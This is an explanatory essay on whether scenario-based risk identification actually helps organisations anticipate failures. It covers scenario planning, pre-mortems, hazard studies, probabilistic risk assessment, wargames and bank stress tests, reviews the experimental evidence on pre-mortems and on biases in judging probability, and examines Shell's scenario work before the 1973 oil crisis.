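# Does scenario-based risk identification anticipate failures in high-stakes organisations?

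## What would count as anticipating a failure?

Scenario-based risk identification means writing down in advance how an organisation could come to serious harm. Each scenario describes a sequence of events leading to an outcome that its writers want to prepare for, whether or not they expect it to happen. Energy companies, armed forces, intelligence services and banks all do some version of this, and European Union rules now call for developers of the most advanced AI models to do it too.

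The French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close military ties, began using scenario planning in the 1950s, and Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s, as Chermack, Crawford and colleagues recount in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (2026). Chemical engineers, nuclear regulators and bank supervisors developed their own methods. All these groups hope that people who look for a failure beforehand will handle it better than people who wait for it. Whether they do is a factual question, but answering it requires being clear about what each method is supposed to deliver.

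### The methods

*Scenario planning* means building several contrasting accounts of the future and testing a strategy against each. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, divide the published methods into four phases: preparing the project, analysing the environment, developing the scenarios and using them. Typically the team starts from a decision that managers have to make, lists the forces that could affect it, ranks them by impact and uncertainty, and writes scenarios around those that rank high on both. It then checks how the strategy fares in each scenario and picks signposts, which are early signs that a scenario is coming true. The team works from expert opinion and trend data, and produces a handful of scenarios with some options attached. Users mostly claim that the process gives managers a less rigid picture of their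 company and its markets. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, report that there are at least 23 distinct ways of building the scenarios and that researchers have tested few of them.

A *pre-mortem* takes much less effort. The psychologist Gary Klein described the procedure for managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, especially those that would normally be impolitic to mention. The members then take turns reading out one reason each until they have shared them all, and the project manager later reviews the reasons for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein's main claim is that the exercise makes it safe to speak up. In one of his examples, a man who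 had sat silent through a long kickoff meeting used the pre-mortem to point out that military planning software would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

Engineers prefer a more exhaustive method, the *hazard study*, which is a structured search of a technical system for ways it can cause harm. The best-known kind is HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study. The British chemical company ICI developed it in the early 1960s, and the chemical industry adopted it widely after the Flixborough disaster killed 28 people. A team goes through the design piece by piece and asks what happens if each flow, pressure or temperature departs from its design value, using guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse". ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence, uses the example of a fuel transfer between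 two ships. Under "no flow", the team finds that someone may have left the pump's inlet valve closed. The pump then runs dry, may leak into the sea and may cause a fire, so the team recommends an automatic cut-out. The output is a long log of such entries. The guide says the guidewords "ensure complete coverage of all possible problems", but its list of disadvantages includes that the method focuses on single failures and can miss combinations.

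*Probabilistic risk assessment* deals with combinations by arithmetic. The analyst breaks an accident into chains of component failures and human errors and combines their probabilities. In the version that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the analyst fixes on an outcome such as damage to the reactor core, lists the initiating events that could lead there (a broken cooling pipe, say) and estimates how often each occurs. An event tree then traces how the plant responds, and fault trees show which combinations of failures would disable a whole system. The total is

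F = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ

where fᵢ is the yearly frequency of initiating event i, and pᵢ is the probability, added up over every chain that starts from it, that the core ends up damaged. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and one break in 500 leads to core damage (invented numbers), that pipe contributes one accident in 500,000 years. An initiating event that nobody thought of contributes nothing, however dangerous it is. The NRC presents its results as ranges because reality is more complex than any model, and values the method for exposing subtle weaknesses and pointing inspectors to the equipment that matters most.

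In a *wargame*, players make decisions from a starting scenario, opponents try to defeat them, and umpires rule on the consequences. The players' decisions shape what happens next, and the organisers are left with a record of what people chose and why. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) lists the discovery of previously unidentified factors and questions as one of the benefits. Intelligence services also use *structured analytic techniques*, which are set procedures meant to reduce bias, such as scoring each piece of evidence against competing hypotheses.

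A *stress test* is a calculation of the losses that a bank or banking system would suffer under a specified adverse scenario. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (2026), feeds its own scenario and data from the banks into models that project losses, revenues and capital ratios. The 2026 scenario is a severe global recession in which US unemployment peaks at 10 per cent, and 32 banks must take the test. According to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*, the tests help ensure that large banks can keep lending in such a recession, and the results partly determine how much capital each bank must hold. Supervisors also run *exploratory scenarios*, which carry no capital requirement, and *reverse stress tests*, in which a bank starts from its own collapse and works back to the events that could cause it.

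### Preparing without predicting

Most people who run these exercises deny that they are forecasting. Chermack and colleagues describe scenario planning as a way to manage uncertainty "without trying to predict the future". The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its scenarios "are not forecasts". The UK Ministry of Defence holds that a wargame can show that something is plausible but never that it is probable, and the French armed forces take the same view in CICDE's *Wargaming Handbook* (2024).

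Derbyshire and colleagues defend this position by distinguishing small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as a dice game, one can list everything that might happen and sensibly put odds on each outcome. A company's next twenty years are a large world because things will happen that nobody could have listed, so any odds would be spurious. Scenarios can still loosen managers' attachment to whatever worked last time. A firm that has rehearsed three wrong futures may still react faster to a fourth than a firm that planned for only one. On this view, missing a crisis does not by itself show that a scenario exercise failed.

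Other evidence could, though. If managers who have been through an exercise respond to surprises no faster and no more flexibly than managers who haven't, the exercise didn't prepare them. If their plans look the same afterwards as before, it is hard to say what the preparation consisted of. Coverage still matters, because preparation costs money. An organisation that picks four scenarios out of thousands is judging that those four are worth its attention, and a bank that holds capital against a property crash has chosen which crash to prepare for. The forecasting researchers Philip Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic, quoted by Axios in *A new science of prediction* (2020), complain that scenarios "often provide too panoramic a view of the future to be useful". They would attach signposts to each scenario and have forecasters put odds on those. The two camps disagree about whether odds are possible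 at all, as Tetlock and Scoblic explain in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021).

Organisations that say their exercises are not predictions still tend to claim credit when one proves right. In the same handbook that calls wargames "not predictive", the UK Ministry of Defence credits a British wargame of 1905 with anticipating the Schlieffen plan, Germany's plan for attacking France, and says the Royal Navy's U-boat games "successfully predicted" acoustic torpedoes. Organisations can reasonably decline to judge exercises by whether they predicted events, but not if they count the successes and ignore the failures. Counting both may lead to a view closer to that of INTRAC's *Scenario planning* (2024), a guide for charities, which says the technique does not have "a particularly good track record in predicting major changes".

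### Coverage, weighting, uptake and effect

The question "Did they see it coming?" combines four questions that can have different answers. In an invented example, engineers at a power station cooled by seawater write twelve scenarios in 2015. In the seventh, a storm clogs the water intake with seaweed, the main pumps trip, and the reserve pump has to take over. Such a storm arrives in 2021.

*Coverage* is whether the scenarios written beforehand included the failure that occurred, or its mechanism. In this case, they did. If the list had contained only "loss of cooling", coverage would be less clear, because that phrase could equally describe a burst pipe or a power cut.

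*Weighting* is whether the engineers judged the covered failure likely enough and severe enough. Suppose they put the seaweed at once in 500 years and ranked it eleventh of twelve, while the harbour master's log showed three such storms since 1970. They had the right story and filed it in the wrong place. (The storm of 2021 doesn't prove that on its own, since rare things do happen. The log does.)

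A scenario has *uptake* if it changed a decision before the event. Suppose the engineers weighted it well, and in 2016 the managers ordered a monthly test of the reserve pump. The order counts as uptake only if they would not have given it without the scenario, so it would not count if the station's insurer already required the test.

*Effect* is whether the changed decision reduced the harm. The reserve pump might start and the station shut down safely, so that the storm costs £2 million instead of £40 million. Or the seaweed might block the reserve pump too, in which case five years of regular testing would not reduce the loss.

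The questions mostly come in that order, but an exercise can fail on coverage and still have a real effect. For example, the managers might have bought the reserve pump because of a scenario about an oil spill, even though nobody at the station ever thought of seaweed. Practitioners call this preparation at its best, and any fair scoring has to allow for it.

### Why success stories prove little

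*Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes the literature on scenario planning as "replete with case examples of apparent success stories", but rates them as scientifically "extremely weak". Part of the trouble is that predictions can be too vague to score clearly. In December 2000 the US National Intelligence Council published a long-range outlook called *Global Trends 2015*. According to The Washington Times (2012), it predicted further terrorist attacks on American "military and diplomatic facilities abroad" but mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor an attack on American soil. Whether that counts as anticipating the September 11 attacks nine months later depends on how strictly the prediction is judged.

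Old forecasts raise the same difficulty. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study by the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which didn't define "reliable". Few of the old forecasters stated how confident they were. Almost none of the exercises allowed a comparison with guessing, and a hit rate means very little without one.

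An invented example shows how little a match with a broad scenario proves. An organisation writes 20 broad scenarios, such as "a key supplier fails" or "a cyberattack disrupts operations". Over the next decade it suffers 5 crises, and 3 of them, or 60 per cent, match a scenario on the list. Now take 20 equally broad scenarios at random from other organisations' lists, and suppose that each has a 3.4 per cent chance of fitting any given crisis. If matches are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 fits a given crisis is 1 − 0.966²⁰, or about one half. The random list would then match 3 or more of the 5 crises about half the time, so the organisation's result is about what chance would produce. The random list would match 4 or more crises about 19 per cent of the time, and all 5 about 3 per cent of the time.

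The verdict would be different if the scenarios were specific. If a randomly chosen scenario fits a given crisis only 0.2 per cent of the time, three matches out of five would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tries. Broad scenarios may still be the right choice for an organisation that wants to be ready for any loss of supply, whatever the cause. But the evidence for them then has to come from uptake and effect, because broad scenarios achieve coverage too easily.

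Selection is a problem as well as vagueness. Case studies and reports rarely cover crises that scenario workshops missed. Organisations that pay for months of scenario work are also likely to be rich, patient and already worried about the future, so they might have coped better than their rivals without it.

Whether scenarios helped also depends on what would have happened without them. In 2005 planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. The centre's leaders, many of whom thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006. The centre later moved towards partnerships anyway, and according to the case study that Chermack and colleagues summarise, the scenario process started that shift. That may be right, but commercial spaceflight grew regardless,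 and the centre might have made the same shift without the scenarios.

### Which evidence to trust

Randomised experiments rank first because only they deal directly with that last problem. Chance decides who does the exercise, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. These experiments get the top score on the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, a five-point ranking of study designs. Derbyshire and colleagues also want participants to be a random sample of the people who would use the method in practice, and they know of no scenario-planning experiment that has met this standard. The few existing experiments have mostly used graduate students, since hardly any company will let a researcher randomly choose which of its executives take part. No experiment runs long enough to include a catastrophe, so these studies measure participants' judgement rather than the exercise's effect on outcomes.

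The next kind of evidence is a back-test over many crises, in which a researcher compares a full set of dated scenarios or warnings with everything that went wrong afterwards. A good back-test includes the misses and a baseline, such as the random list above. It is the best evidence there is on coverage and weighting, but much weaker evidence on whether anyone listened.

Inquiries into single failures are needed to establish who saw a scenario, when, and what they did about it. Official investigators can often compel testimony and read the minutes. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that case studies show how a process works, while experiments show what it causes, and that each is incomplete alone. The weakness of inquiries is selection. Because investigators arrive after disasters, they already know the outcome, and they see the scenarios that people ignored but seldom the ones that prevented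 a failure.

Testimony ranks last among the kinds of evidence, though it is the most common. Most writing on scenario planning explains how to do it and, in Frith and Tapinos's words, "asserts its effectiveness". The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 evaluative studies of scenario planning and still called for research on a broader evidence base. Some testimony is also unfavourable. After some fifty years in the field, Molitor wrote in *Scenarios* (2009) that he could not recall a single scenario exercise in his own experience that had been worth the time and effort, though he added that there were exceptions.

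## Do pre-mortems and scenarios improve judgement in experiments?

Researchers have run more than a dozen experiments on pre-mortems, most of them small and many of them on students. Some researchers counted the reasons for failure that people thought of, some measured people's confidence in the plan, and only a few tested whether people's judgements were correct. Writers on management tend to treat these measures as interchangeable. There is fair evidence that a pre-mortem produces more reasons and lowers confidence, but much weaker evidence that it helps people correctly predict what will go wrong.

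### The 30 per cent claim

Klein cited one piece of research in support of the pre-mortem. According to his 2007 article, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", a figure that nearly everyone who recommends pre-mortems repeats.

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in *Back to the Future* (1989), did not measure whether anyone was correct. They asked people to explain events and varied how they described them. Nicholson (2019), in *Moving the Frame Forward*, a doctoral thesis on group decisions, gives an example. Some participants read that an executive completed a report by the deadline, and others read that the executive may have completed it. The researchers also varied the tense, so that for some participants the deadline still lay ahead. People who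 took the event as certain gave more reasons, and people who took it as uncertain found it harder to explain. The reasons for certain events were also more often specific incidents. But the researchers could not conclude that the explanations were any better. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the 30 per cent is an increase in the number of reasons, and that the study did not assess their quality. (An imaginary executive has no true reason for finishing on time, so it is hard to see how it could have.)

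Suppose a team would normally list ten reasons why its project might fail, and a pre-mortem raises that to thirteen. The extra three might include the one that later causes the project to fail, or they might all restate that the budget is tight. The 1989 result fits both possibilities equally well.

Later retellings have moved further from the experiment. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper by contractors who run US nuclear sites, cites Klein's article as showing that the technique increased "the ability to identify risks by up to 30%". Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* changes this to "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", a different claim that nobody has tested.

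Even the number of extra reasons a pre-mortem produces depends on the method it is compared with. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared it with an exercise in which people think through the worst case. Among 72 people who worked individually on an engineering plan, the number of reasons or solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods. Among 82 people who worked in person on a more complex and unfamiliar plan, some alone and some in groups, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. The methods produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so it may be worth doing both. An organisation that already considers the worst case would probably gain less from a pre-mortem than one that does no such exercise.

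It is easy to show that pre-mortems produce many risks in the field. The Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which treats nuclear waste, adopted them soon after Klein's article. Across 39 sessions, its teams recorded 1,232 risks, an average of 32 in about three hours. According to EFCOG, the facilitator there tells the team that the project failed so badly that former colleagues avoid eye contact in the street. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure in silence for up to twenty minutes, then reads them out. The team works out a response to each risk, and members can put sticky notes on the three that worry them most. EFCOG also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project.

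Nineteen projects then went on to a full risk register. Of the 425 risks in those registers, 313 (74 per cent) came from the pre-mortem and the rest from a later activity-by-activity review of each project. The pre-mortem had the advantage of coming first, since whichever exercise a team does first will collect the obvious risks. The later review still found about a quarter of the risks, in roughly the same mix of serious and minor ones. EFCOG had almost eight years of records and could have compared the early lists with the problems the projects later ran into, but it measured speed and the share of registered risks instead.

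### Is lower confidence an improvement?

Klein helped to run the best-known test of the pre-mortem's effect on confidence. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010), Veinott, Klein and Wiggins gave 178 university students a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. The five conditions included a pre-mortem, a critique, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence also recovered most in the pre-mortem group. Whether that recovery was justified depends on how good the solutions were, which confidence ratings don't measure.

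Later trials have also found a drop in confidence. In *Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to judge a plan for responding to an email about a security breach at their university. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. Imagining success made no detectable difference compared with the unrelated task. The researchers also expected group pre-mortems to lower confidence more than individual ones, but found no significant difference in a second experiment with 43 students. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction.

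The largest trials are less favourable to pre-mortems. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball playoff or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. They then imagined the outcome and listed at least two reasons why they had failed, why they had succeeded, or why things had turned out as they did. Some of the studies also included a group that skipped this exercise. Imagining failure reduced confidence, most clearly in comparison with imagining success. It also led people to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, more than their own skill or effort. People who had imagined failure were no more likely to act on a chance to improve their results, for example by doing some research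 or changing a prediction.

That last finding bears directly on uptake, and it is a null result from by far the largest sample. It still warrants caution, because the participants were individuals recruited online, with no colleagues and no plan in the usual sense, and because basketball results do depend on luck, so some of those who blamed it were presumably right. But a project manager can do little with a list made up mostly of bad weather and bad luck.

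Brief training can also reduce overconfidence, and it takes less time than a pre-mortem. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. The case for spending an afternoon on a pre-mortem therefore has to rest on the possible causes of failure it identifies.

Lower confidence is only an improvement if people were too confident to begin with. We can't tell from most experiments whether they were, because nobody knows whether the flu plan or the email plan was any good. Nicholson, Hopthrow and Randsley de Moura (2020), in *Mental Simulation and The Individual Preference Effect*, used a task with a right answer. Participants chose one of three candidates to head a new university campus. Sixteen facts described each candidate, and the best candidate had eight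 favourable facts where the others had four. About four in five participants who saw all the facts on one page chose correctly. Others first saw a partial list that made a weaker candidate look best, and many of them stuck with that candidate even after seeing all the facts.

Participants then did an exercise modelled on a pre-mortem. They imagined that they had hired their candidate and that the first year had gone badly. They wrote down why, suggested remedies, and decided whether to keep the candidate or pick another. A control group did a word task.

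The exercise helped people who had stuck with the weaker candidate. In the first trial, 6 of 19 switched to the best candidate, compared with none of 20 in the control group. In the second trial, on people in full-time work, 6 of 30 switched, compared with 3 of 36 in the control group. But among people who had seen everything on one page, the number choosing the best candidate fell from 81 before the exercise to 69 afterwards across both trials, while the matching control groups went from 89 to 90. The fall was not statistically significant in either trial alone, but the loss of confidence in the best candidate was significant.

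The exercise moved twelve people to the right answer and, on balance, twelve away from it. About a quarter of the people who were wrong corrected themselves, and about 15 per cent of those who were right switched to a wrong answer. If those rates held elsewhere, which is very uncertain with numbers this small, a pre-mortem would do more good than harm only where at least about four in ten initial choices were wrong. That may well be true of large projects, which have a poor record, but it is less likely for, say, the emergency procedures at a well-run plant.

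Groups show a similar pattern. In one of the face-to-face trials in Nicholson's thesis, 28 groups of four students imagined that their preferred candidate had failed. Seven groups then moved the best candidate up their ranking, and seven moved the same candidate down. Nicholson accepts that some groups may have felt obliged to change their minds after hearing that their decision had failed. Results were better in a later trial, in which members did not first record a private preference. Twelve of 35 groups moved the best candidate up, compared with 2 of 19 control groups, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Moves down did not increase significantly.

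### Finding the risk that mattered

One experiment does test something close to coverage. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) used a real project to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The project had run into problems its planners had not foreseen. The researchers randomly divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes to the plan. Senior faculty members scored the lists without knowing which technique had produced them. Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams found more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible, and proposed more useful changes. They were also better at finding the problems that the original planners had not foreseen.

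This is the best evidence that pre-mortems help people anticipate what will happen, and it comes from experienced professionals. But the experiment covered only one project and had between 17 and 25 teams, so a handful of sharp engineers in one group could have affected the result. The teams also only had to write the risk down, without having to choose it from among other risks and spend money on it, which is where the power station engineers in the earlier example went wrong.

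*Premortem light* (2016) reports the only trial with physical consequences, in which 48 officer cadets at Michigan Tech, working in small teams, tackled six unfamiliar field challenges on a kind of obstacle course. Each team used a quick pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and the course took no longer overall. Because every team used both methods, differences in ability between teams can't explain the result. In this trial at least, a changed judgement led to a better outcome. But the cadets carried out their own plans straight away and saw the results within minutes, whereas a bank or a refinery might wait twenty years.

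### Why detailed stories seem likely

Pre-mortems mostly produce short reasons for failure, while scenarios join events into a story. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how stories distort people's judgements of probability.

The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake of judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. It is always a mistake, because

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

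and the second factor can't be more than 1. Take the power station again, with invented numbers. Suppose seaweed clogs the intake in 6 per cent of years. The main pumps trip in a third of those cases, which brings the probability down to 2 per cent. The reserve pump then fails one time in twenty, which makes it 0.1 per cent. Every added step makes the story twenty or three times less likely, but it also makes the story easier to picture. A reader who doubted that seaweed could threaten a power station now sees exactly how it would happen.

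Professional forecasters also mistakenly judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one of its parts. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events, although the suspension could have come about in many other ways. The combination seemed about three times as likely because the invasion provided a reason for the suspension.

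In the closely related *unpacking effect*, people give a higher total probability to an event when they judge its parts separately. If the station's managers were asked how likely it is to lose cooling in the next ten years, they might say 10 per cent. If they were then asked separately about seaweed (5 per cent), jellyfish (4), a burst pipe (4), a power cut (5) and anything else (3), their answers would add up to 21 per cent. The way someone divides up the question can therefore double the answer, even though the event is the same and the managers have learned nothing in between. The higher figure isn't necessarily too high, because the managers might have forgotten about jellyfish until somebody mentioned them, in which case 10 per cent was too low.

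Conversely, people give too little weight to causes that nobody lists. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein demonstrated this in *Fault Trees* (1978) by showing people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch, and those who saw the full diagram put about 8 per cent under "all other problems".

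Another group saw the diagram without the branches for starting system, ignition and vandalism. People with the full diagram had put 39 per cent of failures there, so the estimate for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent. When the researchers instead left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, the estimate should have been about 61 per cent but was 23 per cent. People had spread most of the missing probability over the remaining branches. Experienced car mechanics did little better, although they almost certainly knew about omitted causes such as ignition faults.

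This experiment seems the most worrying of those here for organisations that write scenarios. A board that reads twelve well-drafted scenarios also has an incomplete list, like the diagram with missing branches, and nobody in the room knows what has been left out. The mechanics would have recognised the missing branches at once if someone had pointed them out, but a board facing a kind of failure that has never happened doesn't have that advantage. Adding a thirteenth scenario called "something else" won't help much, since the car diagram had such a branch and people gave it too small a share of the failures.

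Tetlock, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), tested how working through scenarios affects professional forecasters. Experts judged how likely various futures were for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might secede, and then worked through scenarios for how each future might come about. They raised their probabilities for so many futures that the totals for mutually exclusive ones exceeded 100 per cent, and their forecasts became less accurate as a result. The experts whom Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and had been the better forecasters, inflated their estimates more than the hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. Foxes are good at imagining how things might happen, and the exercise encouraged them to do more of it.

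### Experiments in which scenarios helped

Defenders of scenario planning can reply that they never asked for probabilities. Schoemaker goes further and argues in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that the distortion is useful because it counteracts another bias. Managers are usually too sure that the future will resemble the present, so a vivid story that makes an unfamiliar future seem likelier may bring them closer to the truth. In his experiments, management students who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This is normally an improvement, because when people give ranges they are 90 per cent sure of, the true values tend to fall outside them far more than 10 per cent of the time.

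Schoemaker and Tetlock disagree less than it might appear. Both found that imagining a future makes it seem more likely. This helps if managers put the chance of an event at 1 per cent when it is really 5, and a scenario raises their estimate to 4, but a similar push makes their estimate worse if they start at 5 per cent and the true chance is 1. Nicholson's pre-mortem trials ran into the same difficulty, because each exercise pushes judgement in one direction whether or not it needs correcting. Both exercises suit complacent people, and those in charge may not be the best judges of complacency.

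Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013) examined a different bias, framing, which is the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. Students who used scenario planning showed less framing bias than students who used conventional strategy tools, and their decisions scored better on quality. This is a real benefit, but a manager who resists framing may still fail to foresee a supplier's collapse.

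*How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes workshops that Phadnis and colleagues ran for company leaders and public transport planners in the United States as part of a national study of freight. Roads, ports and railways take years to plan and last for decades, so planners have to commit money without knowing what future conditions will be. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), the researchers report that scenarios did not consistently raise or lower the experts' confidence, but did change their opinions of particular investments. The experts judged an investment more favourably after a scenario in which it was useful and less favourably after one in which it wasn't. After several scenarios, they leaned towards options that would leave them room to change course.

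The preference for flexibility is the best experimental support for the idea that scenarios prepare people without predicting anything. It came from real planners considering the kind of investment they actually make. But flexibility costs money, and nobody will know for decades whether these experts would have spent it well. The other result is a reason for caution, because if experts' opinions follow whichever scenario they have just read, whoever chooses the scenarios has a good deal of influence over the decision.

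### From the laboratory to the organisation

Laboratory trials may well underestimate how much pre-mortems help. Students who have just met don't have a boss or a promotion to worry about, so experiments on them leave out the reluctance to speak up that pre-mortems are supposed to overcome. Nicholson's group trials come closest to testing whether they do overcome it. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, but nobody told them so. Groups that imagined failure were more likely to notice this, which suggests that their members were sharing more of what they knew. In one trial they also reported slightly more friction, though that difference could be due to chance.

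Other features of the laboratory make both exercises look better than they are. The participants are new to the technique, the researchers are keen on it, and no one's budget depends on the result. No participants in these trials used a technique more than the cadets, who each did three quick pre-mortems. A company that runs one every quarter might get better at it or might start copying the previous quarter's list, and the experiments don't indicate which is more likely.

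Pre-mortems in government face difficulties that psychology experiments can't reproduce. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council about pre-mortems on national security strategy, warn that the results, or even the fact that a pre-mortem was held, could leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for the strategy. Some participants might also use the exercise to weaken the plan, or to delay it in pursuit of one with no risk. They suggest holding pre-mortems "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record". Officials probably do speak more freely that way, but without a record nobody can check after a failure whether the group had anticipated it.

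## Did scenario planning help Shell and other companies foresee shocks?

Royal Dutch Shell is the usual example of a company that scenario planning helped. Its planners did describe something close to the 1973 energy crisis before it happened, but it is much harder to find a decision that Shell made differently as a result, and harder still to find one that benefited the company. The popular account, repeated in strategy+business, is that the planners warned Shell's managing directors about the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock and the 1986 collapse of the oil market. Shell (2013) likewise says that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it".

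### What the planners wrote before October 1973

In the late 1960s Shell planned with a computer system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, writes in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that as late as January 1971 the company's forecasters could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Also in 1971, Shell began experimenting with scenarios under Ted Newland, a company veteran, and Pierre Wack, a planner from its French subsidiary.

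*Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985) is Wack's own account of scenario planning at Shell. The first set, in 1971, had four scenarios. In one, business continued as usual. In another, the oil-producing governments tripled their tax on each barrel in 1975, when their Teheran price agreement with the oil companies came up for renegotiation. The third described slow economic growth, and the fourth described a shift to coal and nuclear power. Top managers found nothing in the four scenarios that they could act on.

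The team then studied each exporting country, which was probably the best work it did. It asked how much oil the country had left and how much revenue the government could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but could not spend the income from pumping at full capacity, so it would do better to leave some oil in the ground. Indonesia could have spent almost any amount but didn't have the oil. No exporter had both plenty of reserves and plenty of uses for the money. Importers were about to need far more oil every year. Producers would therefore restrict output or raise prices out of self-interest, whatever they thought of the West.

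In September 1972 Wack presented six new scenarios in two families. In the first family, a supply disruption coincided with the 1975 talks and prices rose substantially by the end of that year. In the second, energy remained sufficient, and Wack included these scenarios largely to discredit them. One required ten years of low growth. Another required "three miracles": huge oil finds everywhere at once, producers happy to run down their reserves, and no war or accident while nobody had spare capacity. By 1973 the team regarded a disruption as certain, but did not know when it would come or how high prices would go. It added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret having prepared too early.

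The disruption came in October 1973, when Arab producers cut supplies over Western support for Israel in the Yom Kippur war. Wack's team was right about the underlying mechanism, since producers could use oil as a weapon only because the market was so tight. But it was wrong about the date by about two years, and had expected a negotiation to be the trigger, not a war. It also greatly underestimated the price. Jefferson reports that oil reached $6.15 in the highest scenario of January 1973, but the official price of Gulf crude was $11.65 a year later. That scenario was still impressive for a company that had been thinking in terms of $2.75 two years earlier.

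But BP and other oil companies also warned governments, according to *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), a history based on Wack's papers and British government archives. For *Living in the Futures* (2013), Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario work. They had little reason to be unkind to Shell, yet they found "no solid examples" of it anticipating developments better than other companies, and they specifically included the oil crises of the 1970s.

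### Who acted on the warning

After the presentation of September 1972, Shell's top managers decided to extend scenario planning to the larger operating companies and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Wack then took the scenarios to the next level of managers and thought he had won over a large share of them. Within months he found that "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), two long-standing advocates of the method, give a harsher account in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*. They write that Shell ignored its first scenarios because a small group of planners in London had developed them without involving enough top leaders.

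A third of decision centres would be a respectable result, but it is unclear what those centres did. Wack's article doesn't name any refinery or tanker that Shell cancelled before October 1973, and it describes executives who were reluctant to slow the expansion of either in a company "having an affair with expansion". Wack adds that the events of October soon convinced any managers who still had doubts. That may be true, but managers who were convinced only after the crisis began learned of it from the news rather than from the scenarios.

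Insiders do trace one unsuccessful early investment to the scenarios. In 1971 the planners had reasoned that higher oil prices would increase the use of coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf Oil's nuclear reactor business. Jimmy Davidson, then head of planning, later recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues had "resulted directly" in Shell's coal and nuclear investments. Shell eventually concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out its share in 1981. The planners were right about oil and their work clearly influenced Shell's investment, but the company lost money because they misjudged what would replace oil.

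Turnbull gives an example more favourable to scenario planning. Shell had begun to diversify in 1967, when Newland first warned of a coming crisis, and some of the diversification money went into geophysical research that helped Shell and Esso find the Brent oil field in the North Sea in 1971. Brent was a great success, but an oil company has reason to look for oil even without scenarios.

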